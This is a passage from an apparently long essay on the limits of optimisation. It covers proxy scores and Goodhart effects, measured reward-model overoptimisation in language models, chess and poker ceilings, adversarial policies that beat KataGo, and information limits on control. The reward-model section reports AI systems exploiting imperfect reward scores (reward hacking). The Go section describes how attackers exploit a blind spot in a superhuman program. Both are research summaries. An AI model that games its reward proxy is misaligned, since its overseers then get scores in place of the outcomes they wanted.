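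The result for thin tails can fail if the error depends even slightly on the payoff. Suppose true payoffs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for options whose payoff is within 1 of the average, and zero for all others. If the larger error applied to every option, stricter selection would raise the expected payoff without limit. Here the expected payoff approaches 1 instead, because almost every very high score belongs to an option with a payoff near the average and a large positive error. Scoring the best options more accurately makes the search worse, because they no longer get the large positive errors that would raise their scores.

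Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, payoff and error are jointly normal and the payoff has the larger variance. Stricter selection then still raises the expected payoff without limit, whatever the correlation between the two. In the second, the payoff is exponentially distributed, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the payoff is small. Stricter selection then drives the expected payoff down to zero, the lowest possible value and well below that of a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the error averages zero at every level of payoff but has its heaviest tail for options with very low payoffs. The expected payoff then falls without limit. These examples don't show how often real scores behave this way.

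The theorems also describe a limit that no finite set reaches. As Kwa and colleagues note, errors on a finite set have a largest value and so cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, the payoff depends on the shape of the errors over the range that a search covers. The rare large error in the table is bounded, so the payoff eventually rises without limit, but an agent that stops at 1,000 candidates would have done better to stop at 100.

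### Reward models

Some of the most careful measurements of this problem come from research on language models. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. They then use its score as a proxy for human preference, either to pick the best of *n* answers or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Picking the best of *n* can help a great deal. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI reports that WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, did better when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers than when WebGPT was trained by reinforcement learning.

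Gao and colleagues wanted to know when picking answers by an imperfect score stops helping. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true payoff. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these choices. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold model's scores for those answers.

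They measured the strength of selection by *KL divergence*, which compares the distribution of answers after selection, P, with the original distribution, Q. It is the average of log(P/Q) over answers drawn from P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For the best of *n* answers, it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The derivation uses *u*, the fraction of the original answers that score lower than a given answer. This fraction is uniform between 0 and 1 before selection and has density *nu*^(*n* − 1) afterward, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the formula. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10.

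Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* selection and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted numbers. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 54 answers, for example, the gain would be gone at about 440,000. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

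The ρ calculation predicts the rising part of the curve, because the expected maximum of *n* normal draws grows roughly in proportion to *d*. Independent normal errors alone would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

Larger proxies reached higher peaks, and β shrank smoothly as they grew. Training a proxy on more comparisons also helped once it had at least about 2,000, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. When a larger model wrote the answers, the gold score started higher and gained less from selection, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A better generator therefore did not let the agent optimize further against the same proxy before the gold score fell, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

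The gold model was also imperfect. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked a sponge, which is correct. With 100 it picked a tornado, and with 30,000 it picked a pothole. The gold model scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the mismatch between what a judge rewards and what people want.

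### Replications and corrections

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on human choices without a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, though a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-*n*, and gives a procedure for choosing when to stop. The proof cannot cover every proxy, since the payoff never falls when the proxy and true scores are jointly normal and positively correlated.

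*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound, because its derivation ignores repeated answers. If a model gives just two answers, each half the time, even perfect selection changes its distribution by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and keeps growing as *n* increases. It is accurate when *n*² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, as with long answers that a model hardly ever repeats.

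Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence, which keeps the trained model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the scores of the original model's answers have a heavy tail. The model can then reach any average score while barely changing, because a very rare, extremely overrated answer is enough to raise the average. To test whether real reward models have such tails, they used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests that the scoring errors are thin-tailed too but does not show that they are independent of quality. Scores for strings of random text were harder to classify.

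### Raising the limit with better evaluation

A search that stalls because its score is imperfect has not reached the task's ceiling, where better judgement would no longer help. The best of the table's 1,000 candidates is worth 3.24 on average, but an agent with ρ = 0.5 gets 1.62 from the same candidates. It could double its payoff with no new options if it could tell which candidate was best.

Improving the scores can therefore help more than adding candidates. Suppose an agent can make 5,000 ratings, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the true payoff and its own independent noise. If it rates 5,000 candidates once each, the expected payoff of its pick is 1.84. If it rates 1,000 candidates five times each and averages the ratings, the correlation rises to 0.79 and the expected payoff to 2.56. Averaging only removes noise that differs between ratings, so five judges who all overrate long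 answers will still pick one that is too long.

Sometimes changing only the score removes the decline. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-*n* selection on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell as *n* grew, even though the correct answers were among the samples throughout. With a more pessimistic score, accuracy kept rising over the same range.

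Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how quickly more data can raise the limit. If gold scores are normal with standard deviation σ, an agent that has seen *M* comparisons and selects with a KL divergence of *K* can gain at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second term arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant, and the agent knows nothing about any others. With 300,000 comparisons and *p* = 1/1,000, the gain cannot exceed 3.58 standard deviations, however long the search. Ten times as many comparisons raise that bound to 4.17.

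They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per question. As the number of comparisons *M* grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(log *M*). For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) fitted with an R² of 0.992 and log *M* with 0.990, too close to separate the two. For both larger proxies, √(log *M*) predicted the results significantly better than log *M* with noise-free comparisons. Growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse in every setting. The trend also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

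This evidence suggests that a judge that learns only from comparisons needs many times more data for each further gain. An exact check, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, removes this problem for tasks where one exists.

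## Chess and other board games

A board game's rules settle who has won, so it does not need an imperfect score. It also has finitely many positions, so perfect play leads to a definite result, which researchers have computed for several games. For those games, we can check how close good players come to perfect play.

### Games that researchers have solved

Draughts, or checkers, has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. One of their programs worked backwards from the simplest endings until it had the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Others searched forwards from the opening until every line needed for the proof reached one of those positions. The forward search covered only about 10^14 positions, because a proof needs just one good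 reply to each of the opponent's moves.

The resulting strategy never loses, but it does not always win when the opponent blunders, because the proof only had to guarantee a draw. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost just three games between 1950 and 1991. He may have been very close to unbeatable decades before a computer found this strategy, though his opponents may also have missed some of his mistakes.

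In two-player poker, where players can't see each other's cards, perfect play means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a near-perfect strategy for the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Even an opponent using the best possible counter-strategy would win, on average, only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the game's unit of stakes) per hand from the program, Cepheus. Someone who played perfectly against it for 12 hours a day for 70 years could not reliably tell it from an exact solution.

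An equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent, but it is not designed to exploit a weak one. An extended version of the poker paper (2017) reports that Cepheus won about 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a leading program of 2009, while the best strategy against that particular program would have won 441 thousandths. So a player that could not do any better against a perfect opponent can still win only about 4 per cent of what is available against a flawed one.

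People lost far more than the programs did. Bowling and colleagues let visitors to a website play Cepheus and sorted the 821 most active into five groups by their results in half of their games. In the other half, the top group lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand and the bottom group lost 225. Professionals hope to win about 50 per hand from a weaker player.

### How far chess players are from perfect play

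Nobody has solved chess, which has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, but it is probably a draw with perfect play. According to the Hindustan Times column *Black is OK. White has a problem*, the vast majority of games between chess programs end in draws, as do most correspondence games in which players may use these programs.

Suppose that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and that an opponent makes a losing mistake in a share *q* of games. A perfect player wins those games and draws the others. A win scores one point and a draw scores half a point, so the perfect player's average score is *q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = (1 + *q*)/2.

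Chess players express such scores as differences in Elo rating. An average score of *s* corresponds to a lead of 400 log10(*s*/(1 − *s*)) points, so the perfect player leads by 400 log10((1 + *q*)/(1 − *q*)).

| Share of games the opponent blunders away | Perfect player's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 3 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 95% | about 510 |
| 99% | 99.5% | about 920 |

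A strong engine is therefore very close to the same ceiling, while a person is far from it. The share *q* also depends on the perfect player, who could choose the move that is hardest to answer when several moves keep the draw.

We can't measure *q* directly without a perfect opponent, but we can test whether engines still benefit from more search. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, one copy of an engine had two seconds and the other had one. The extra time added 68 rating points for Dragon 2.0 (rated about 3600), 52 for Dragon 2.5 (about 3650) and 38 for Stockfish 14 (about 3700). The share of draws rose across the three engines, from 73 to 76 to 84 per cent.

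Draws make this look more like saturation than it is. The forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* notes that the gain per doubling shrinks much less if draws are excluded. Stockfish's figures imply that the copy with more time won about 13 per cent of the games and lost under 3 per cent, so it won about 83 per cent of the games that had a winner. Dragon 2.0's share was similar, at about 87 per cent. More search still improves the moves, but better moves change the result of fewer games.

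In endgames, the strongest engine seems to have no measurable room left to improve. Programmers have computed tables of perfect results for positions with few pieces, which an engine can look up during a game. The Stockfish project's wiki page *Useful data* reports that tables for up to six pieces added 14.5 rating points to version 6 of the engine and only 2.7 to version 15. With version 17.1 the measured effect was −1.3 points, within the margin of error. The testers started these games from openings that favour one side, because balanced openings produce too many draws to separate engines. Even so, 45 per cent of the 50,000 games with version 17.1 were drawn.

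The best engines still differ in strength at the full game of chess. Chessdom reported that Stockfish and a newcomer, Reckless, qualified for the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, and the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) gives the result as 59–41. That score corresponds to a gap of about 63 rating points, so the runner-up was at least that far from perfect play under the match conditions.

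Estimates of a perfect player's rating are rough. Andreas Strangmüller ran matches, described on the Chessprogramming wiki, in which he repeatedly doubled the thinking time of the engine Komodo 9.3. In the 2016 thread *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos extrapolated from such results that doublings would stop helping at a rating of 3700 to 3800, where Komodo would always draw against itself. He thought such a player would be very close to unbeatable. We can't check this by looking up a newer engine's rating, because ratings from different lists are not comparable. An engine that always draws against its own copy may also have weaknesses that the copy can't exploit.

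### Giving up pieces

Strong chess players sometimes give weaker ones *odds* by starting without a piece. A player without a rook has fewer possible moves and a worse position, and would almost certainly lose every game to a perfect opponent, but against people, skill can make up for a large handicap.

The most extensive evidence comes from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, which has special versions for odds games on the website Lichess. The table draws on two reports by the project, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum post by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on the odds versions. Blitz games give each player a few minutes, rapid games somewhat longer, and classical games an hour or more.

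| Leela starts without | Time limit | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Rapid and blitz | David Navara (2024) | Lost 3–7 |
| Knight | Rapid and blitz | Awonder Liang | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Classical | Joel Benjamin (2025) | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
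| Rook | Classical | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 (2025) | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen, with the opponent missing a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong (2026) | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to finish ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge. Two other grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) failed under the same time limit. Kaufman values a queen at about eight pawns at the start of a game and a knight at about three, so this handicap is worth roughly five pawns.

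More thinking time helps the human a great deal. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical games, though it moved at blitz speed in both and played up to 12 of the classical games at once on a home computer. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess, a human rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. The classical players were mostly young and probably better than their ratings. Winning was still hard, and nobody who scored below 97 per cent on Lichess's accuracy measure won a game with the extra rook.

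Leela's results also depend on how it models the opponent. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman traces the project to a suggestion that Leela would play much better when giving odds if it used a setting called contempt, which makes an engine choose moves as if its opponent were weaker. An engine that assumes perfect replies would rate nearly every move as losing and could not identify the moves that are hardest for a person to answer. Leela lost to Navara with its ordinary settings and beat Liang after switching to settings for odds play, but this is only a rough comparison because the opponents were different.

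### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Programs have also surpassed the best human players at Go, where two players place stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it does not play Go well. It usually lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, because KataGo fails to detect the danger. Human experts have learned this method and can beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

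A perfect player would not lose to such a weak opponent, so KataGo still had a lot of room to improve, which years of games against strong opponents had not revealed. Similarly, leading poker programs beat each other by tiny margins, though a specialist could have won far more from any of them.

The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them:

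- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trick to its training games. A new attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the version from May 2024. KataGo was searching 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times as many as it needs to play at a superhuman level.
- Tseng and colleagues trained a program against nine successive attackers. It learned to beat each one, but an attacker trained separately, with less than 5 per cent as much computation, won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move.
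- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, and the same kind of attack still worked.

The researchers suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself. Both sides then share the same blind spot, so neither exploits it. Even novices can easily learn to defend against the trick. But the attackers could train against a fixed copy of the program and look up how it would respond to any position. A person playing a single game against an unfamiliar system could do neither.

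### The cost of looking further ahead

If each position offers *b* moves, looking *d* moves ahead means examining about *b*^*d* positions. Alpha-beta search skips lines that cannot affect the choice and, at best, examines only about *b*^(*d*/2) positions, as *Checkers Is Solved* explains. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so even in the best case, looking one move further ahead takes about six times as much computation. A million times as much computation adds only about eight moves, four for each side.

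Some writers use computing requirements like these to argue that superhuman AI will achieve little more than people do. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, attributes versions of this argument to the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold. He reconstructs it as a chain of five premises: most tasks that matter are computationally hard; agents can solve only small instances of hard tasks; even the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances; its rewards will be only slightly greater; and the long-term consequences will be small.

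Gwern objects to several of these premises. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, and agents can often settle for something easier. Finding the shortest route through many cities is hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Agents can also change the problem, as when warehouse operators put barcodes on the floor so that robots do not need to recognise their surroundings.

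The route example also partly supports the sceptics, because the known route is so close to the shortest that no planner, however intelligent, could shorten it by even 0.05 per cent. A good approximation avoids the computation needed for an exact answer, but it may leave very little room for improvement.

Gwern also points out that complexity theory leaves out constant factors, such as how fast a machine runs. How much these matter depends on the problem. If running time grows with the square of a problem's size, a machine that is 1,000 times faster can handle problems about 32 times as large, but it can handle only about ten more units if running time doubles with each added unit. Speed alone therefore helps an agent little on the hardest problems, so Gwern's case has to rest on approximations and the value of small gains.

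In a contest, a small gain can matter a lot. Doubling Stockfish's time adds less than half a move of lookahead by the estimate above, but the side with more time won most of the games that weren't drawn. Gwern gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882, against a 2016 version of Komodo rated 3358. The gap implies an average score of 94 per cent for Komodo. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Gwern adds that small advantages can also compound into large ones over time, as they do for investors.

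### Contests outside games

Gwern's reply works best where payoffs depend on doing better than someone else. His examples include investment, races won by a fraction of a second, and markets where the leading firm takes most of the business. He also mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few per cent of revenue. If a shipping company has revenue of 100 and costs of 97, better planning that cuts its costs by 1.5 per cent raises its profit by nearly half, from 3 to almost 4.5.

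The economy as a whole gains only the 1.5 units that the company saved. If its rivals buy the same software, competition will probably force the company to pass the saving on to customers, and its advantage will disappear. In lawsuits, auctions, elections and wars, too, one side's gain comes largely at another's expense. A modest lead in ability could therefore move a lot of money or power from one group to another while total output barely grows.

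Other payoffs are absolute. A slightly better malaria treatment saves slightly more patients, whether or not another laboratory has a worse one. Many activities have both kinds of payoff. For example, a drug company may want both to cure a disease and to patent the cure before its competitors do. The complexity argument is stronger for absolute payoffs, because a small improvement brings only a small gain.

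Chance also limits what a small edge can do, even in a contest. The poker program Cepheus beat a 2011 program by 0.008 big blinds per hand, while luck shifts the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds. After 1,000 hands, Cepheus would be ahead only about 52 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent would take around a million hands. Poker programs can play that many hands quickly, but a company choosing which factory to build or a party choosing a candidate gets far fewer attempts, so an equally small edge could easily go unnoticed for decades.

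## Steering through a narrow control channel

Outside games, most agents see less of their situation than a chess player sees of the board, and they have fewer ways to act on what they see. A driver in fog sees a few metres of road, and a central bank changes its interest rate a few times a year. The *channel capacity* of a link between an agent and its surroundings is the most information that can pass through it per use. A more intelligent agent can use a narrow link better but cannot send more through it than its capacity allows.

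### Why control needs a choice of responses

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out how having too few actions limits control. Suppose a cold night lowers the temperature in a greenhouse by 0 to 5 degrees. The gardener knows the size of the drop before she sets the heater, which can raise the temperature by 0, 1 or 2 degrees. The table shows the net change in temperature.

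| Drop | Heater adds 0 | Heater adds 1 | Heater adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| 5 | −5 | −4 | −3 |

No number appears twice in a column, so each setting can produce a given result for only one of the six drops. With three settings, she can get the same result for at most three drops, so the six drops must lead to at least 6/3 = 2 different results. She reaches this minimum by ending at 0 after the three smallest drops and at −3 after the three largest. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* generalises this. If results never repeat within a column, an agent with R responses to D disturbances gets at least D/R different results.

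The law concerns only the number of different results, not how good they are. If the gardener keeps the greenhouse as close to its starting temperature as she can, she gets 0, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −3. That is four different results instead of two, but the average loss is 1 degree instead of 1.5.

People often quote a stronger version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that this is false in general, because passive protection also removes variety. If thicker glass turned the six possible drops into 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2 degrees, three settings would be enough to keep the temperature constant. The page also describes a bacterium that has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. The number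 of actions an agent has is therefore a poor guide to how much it can achieve.

### What an observed bit is worth

The gardener knew the exact size of the drop, but most agents have only partial information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculate how much such information can help. They measure uncertainty about a system by its *entropy*, −Σ *p* log2 *p*, where *p* is the probability of each state. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a system whose state we know for certain has an entropy of 0. Their bound is

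ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(without feedback) + I(X;C).

ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, and I(X;C) is the controller C's information about the system's state X. Each observed bit therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best blind action could.

In one of their examples, the system is a single bit, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, flipping it blindly leaves it equally likely to be either. A controller that sees the bit can flip it whenever it is 1, so it always ends up as 0. The controller has then used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If the sensor is right only 90 per cent of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits of information, and the same rule removes the same amount of entropy. A controller that could reset the bit to 0 whatever its value would not need to observe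 it.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines the blind term in the bound as the most entropy that a blind action could remove from any starting distribution, which may be more than it can remove from the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four bins, so its entropy is 2 bits. One lever moves a ball from bin 2 to bin 1 and leaves the other bins alone. A second lever moves a ball from bin 3 or 4 to bin 1, but also from bin 1 to bin 3 and from bin 2 to bin 4. Pulling either lever blindly lowers the entropy to 1.5 bits. An agent that observes one bit, whether the ball is in the first two bins or the last two, can always get it into bin 1, which lowers the entropy to 0 and improves on the blind result by 1.5 bits.

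The bound still holds, because the first lever removes a full bit of uncertainty about the position of a ball that is equally likely to be in bin 1 or bin 2. In the proof, once we know what the controller observed, its action is a blind action on the remaining uncertainty, so it removes at most ΔH(without feedback). The total reduction is at most that amount plus I(X;C), the uncertainty that the observation removed.

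### Keeping up with an unstable system

Some systems drift away from their target faster the further off they are, like a broom balanced on a hand. Suppose an uncorrected error quadruples at each step. If the controller's uncertainty about the error is 1 centimetre, it grows to 4 centimetres one step later. A two-bit message can identify which quarter of that range contains the error, which brings the uncertainty back to 1 centimetre. But any new disturbance adds to the uncertainty, so the controller needs more than log2 4 = 2 bits per step, or more than one bit for every doubling of the error.

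The *data-rate theorem* extends this to linear systems with several independent directions of drift, each with its own λ. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives the usual condition as

R > Σ log2|λ|,

where R is the number of bits per step and the sum covers only the directions in which errors grow. A system with λ values of 4, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 2 + 0.585 = 2.585 bits, because errors in the last direction shrink by themselves. The exact requirements depend on the noise, the channel and what counts as stable.

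A controller that receives one of a fixed number of messages at each step needs a little more. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that the smallest sufficient number of messages is λ rounded down, plus one, as long as very large disturbances are rare enough. For λ = 4, that is five messages, or 2.32 bits. For λ between 1 and 2, one bit per step is enough. Most of the time, the bit indicates which side of the target the system is on. At scheduled times, it indicates whether the error is still within the expected range. If it is not, the controller widens the range until it includes the error again.

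The table shows how much control improves with more messages when λ = 4 and each step adds a disturbance of up to 1 centimetre. With M messages, the controller divides the range of possible errors into M equal parts and corrects for the midpoint of the part that contains the actual error. If the largest possible error is E at one step, it is 4E/M + 1 at the next. When M is above 4, the largest possible error settles at 1/(1 − 4/M) centimetres.

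| Messages per step | Bits per step | Largest error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Grows by up to 1 cm per step |
| 5 | 2.32 | 5 cm |
| 6 | 2.58 | 3 cm |
| 8 | 3 | 2 cm |
| 16 | 4 | 1.33 cm |
| 256 | 8 | 1.02 cm |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 cm |

Just above the threshold, an extra quarter of a bit cuts the largest error from 5 to 3 centimetres. Going from 4 bits to 8 cuts it by less than a third of a centimetre, so control has almost saturated by 4 bits.

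Limiting how often the controller can act causes errors that more information per action cannot prevent. If it can act only every second step, a disturbance of 1 centimetre grows to 4 before the next correction, and the second step may add another centimetre. Even with perfect measurements, the error can therefore reach 5 centimetres, or 21 if the controller can act only every third step. More intelligence would help only if the disturbances followed a pattern that the controller could predict.

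Poor sensors impose the same kind of limit as poor communication. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that measurements must supply information about the growing errors at a rate of at least Σ log2|λ|, however well the controller processes the measurements. This rate may not be enough, because their guarantee that the error will shrink to zero requires a higher rate if the remaining uncertainty has an irregular shape.

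### The price of precision

The data-rate theorem covers only the information needed to keep errors from growing without limit, and it gives no useful bound for a system that is stable but noisy. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, prove more generally that to hold a system in a steady state, a controller needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the controller were switched off.

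They apply this to a switch that flips at random γ times per second on average. Keeping it in the right position a fraction ρ of the time takes at least (2ρ − 1)γ log2(ρ/(1 − ρ)) bits per second. For γ = 1, that is 2.5 bits per second for 90 per cent, 6.5 for 99 per cent and 9.9 for 99.9 per cent. Each tenfold reduction in error requires another three to four bits per second, and perfect control would take infinitely many. The controller that achieves this minimum occasionally flips the switch the wrong way, and one that never did so would need more information to keep the switch in the right position as often.

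Leighton and colleagues also model how microbes swim towards food. Earlier estimates suggest that bacteria use around 0.01 bits of information per second to do this. Real bacteria sense only whether conditions are getting better or worse. In the model, the best strategy with such a sensor and so little information is to keep reversing direction, at a rate that depends on the current heading. Some species swim this way. If the model is right, even a superintelligent bacterium with the same sensor would find food hardly any faster, though one with a better sensor could.

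### Influence over distant events

An agent usually cares about things that its actions affect only through a long chain of causes. We can measure its influence at any point in the chain, in bits of optimisation, as the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes with the agent and the distribution under some reference behaviour, such as random output. This divergence cannot increase along the chain.

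To prove it, let A be the agent's output and Y a later event. The KL divergence of the pair (A, Y) splits in two ways:

D(A, Y) = D(A) + D(Y given A) = D(Y) + D(A given Y).

The world responds to a given output in the same way whoever produced it, so D(Y given A) is zero. D(A given Y) cannot be negative. Therefore D(A) ≥ D(Y), and the same argument applies to every later link.

An agent can have a large effect through a narrow channel without achieving many bits. Suppose one switch opens or closes a thousand doors together. An agent that uses it to open them all achieves only one bit, because a random setting of the switch would open them all half the time. If each door had its own switch, there would be 2^1000 possible arrangements, and opening them all would count as 1,000 bits. The other 999 bits come from the electrician who wired the doors together.

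The bound is often too loose to matter. Someone who presses five keys per second on a 32-key keyboard produces 90,000 bits in an hour. Any outcome she can guarantee must therefore have a probability of at least 2^−90,000 under random key presses. This requirement rules out almost nothing she might want. If the reference is a keyboard that nobody touches, D(A) is infinite and the bound rules out nothing.

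### A password worth a million bits

When the controller could see the single bit and flip it, observing that one bit also let it choose freely between two outcomes. With a lock, however, observing *k* bits can add more than *k* bits of choice.

Suppose an agent sends a guess at a random 50-bit password together with a million-bit message. A screen displays the message if the guess is right and only zeros otherwise. We can measure the agent's usable capacity by how much someone reading the screen could learn, on average, about the message the agent sent. Without the password, the agent succeeds about once in 10^15 attempts, so its capacity is about a billionth of a bit. Learning the 50-bit password raises that capacity to a million bits.

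The gains here accelerate because each further bit of the password an agent knows doubles its capacity. An agent that knows 30 bits of the password has a capacity of about 1 bit. Knowing 40 raises its capacity to nearly 1,000 bits, and knowing 49 raises it to 500,000. Speed can also replace observation. If the lock allowed unlimited guesses, a computer making a billion per second would open it within about 13 days.

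This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd, who measure how certain a controller can make the outcome. With a blind agent, the screen will already almost certainly show zeros, so there is almost no entropy left to remove. The password instead lets the agent bring about more outcomes at will.

It does not contradict the theorem about distant events either. The proof assumed that a given output has the same effect whoever sends it. That assumption fails here because an agent that has seen the password sends outputs that match it, while a random output almost never does. The theorem applies again if we treat the password and the output together as the first link in the chain. Compared with random output, an informed agent then achieves 1,000,050 bits at both ends of the chain, 50 for matching the password and a million for the message.

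### Tools, helpers and programs

The main reply to the finite-action argument is that action sets can grow. An agent can build tools, hire people or write a program that acts a billion times while the agent does something else. The ceiling remains, because making a tool and then using it is already one of the agent's finitely many policies. But an estimate of the ceiling based on what the agent can do in its first minute may be far too low.

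The earlier agent, with 10 actions at each of 20 steps, has 10^20 possible sequences. If it spends the first five steps building a control panel with 100 buttons, it can choose among 10^30 sequences in the remaining 15. The panel increases the number of sequences as long as building it takes fewer than ten steps.

Some tools make actions more powerful without adding choices. A crane lets its driver lift many tonnes, but the driver can only choose among the movements the levers allow. Similarly, if the agent has to operate its new machine with the original ten buttons, it still has at most 10^20 sequences to choose from, however large their effects.

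In a small physical system, we can calculate what a wider set of actions is worth. Leighton and colleagues simulated a device from an earlier experiment in which a laser trap holds a microscopic bead. Heat jolts the bead at random, and when a jolt pushes it upward, the controller can raise the trap to keep the gain in height. The original design could move the trap only to the mirror image of its position on the other side of the bead, which kept the energy gained below the theoretical maximum. Letting the trap move more freely greatly improved performance.

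Tools can also make choices that their owner never considers. Someone who picks one of 1,000 thermostats and one of 32 temperatures makes about 15 bits of choice. If the thermostat turns the heating on or off once a minute for a year, it makes 525,600 one-bit choices. Most of the information behind those choices comes from its thermometer, and the rest comes from the engineers who designed it. The owner gets a comfortable room, but in any given weather she can produce at most 32,000 of the 2^525,600 possible heating patterns.

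A short message can have large effects even when the sender has few options. A program of 100 characters, at 7 bits each, can print a billion digits of π. But there are only 2^700 programs of that length and 10^1,000,000,000 strings of a billion digits, so the programs can print almost none of those strings. Although this limit matters little if the agent needs π, it matters a great deal if the agent needs a particular irregular string, such as a long secret key.

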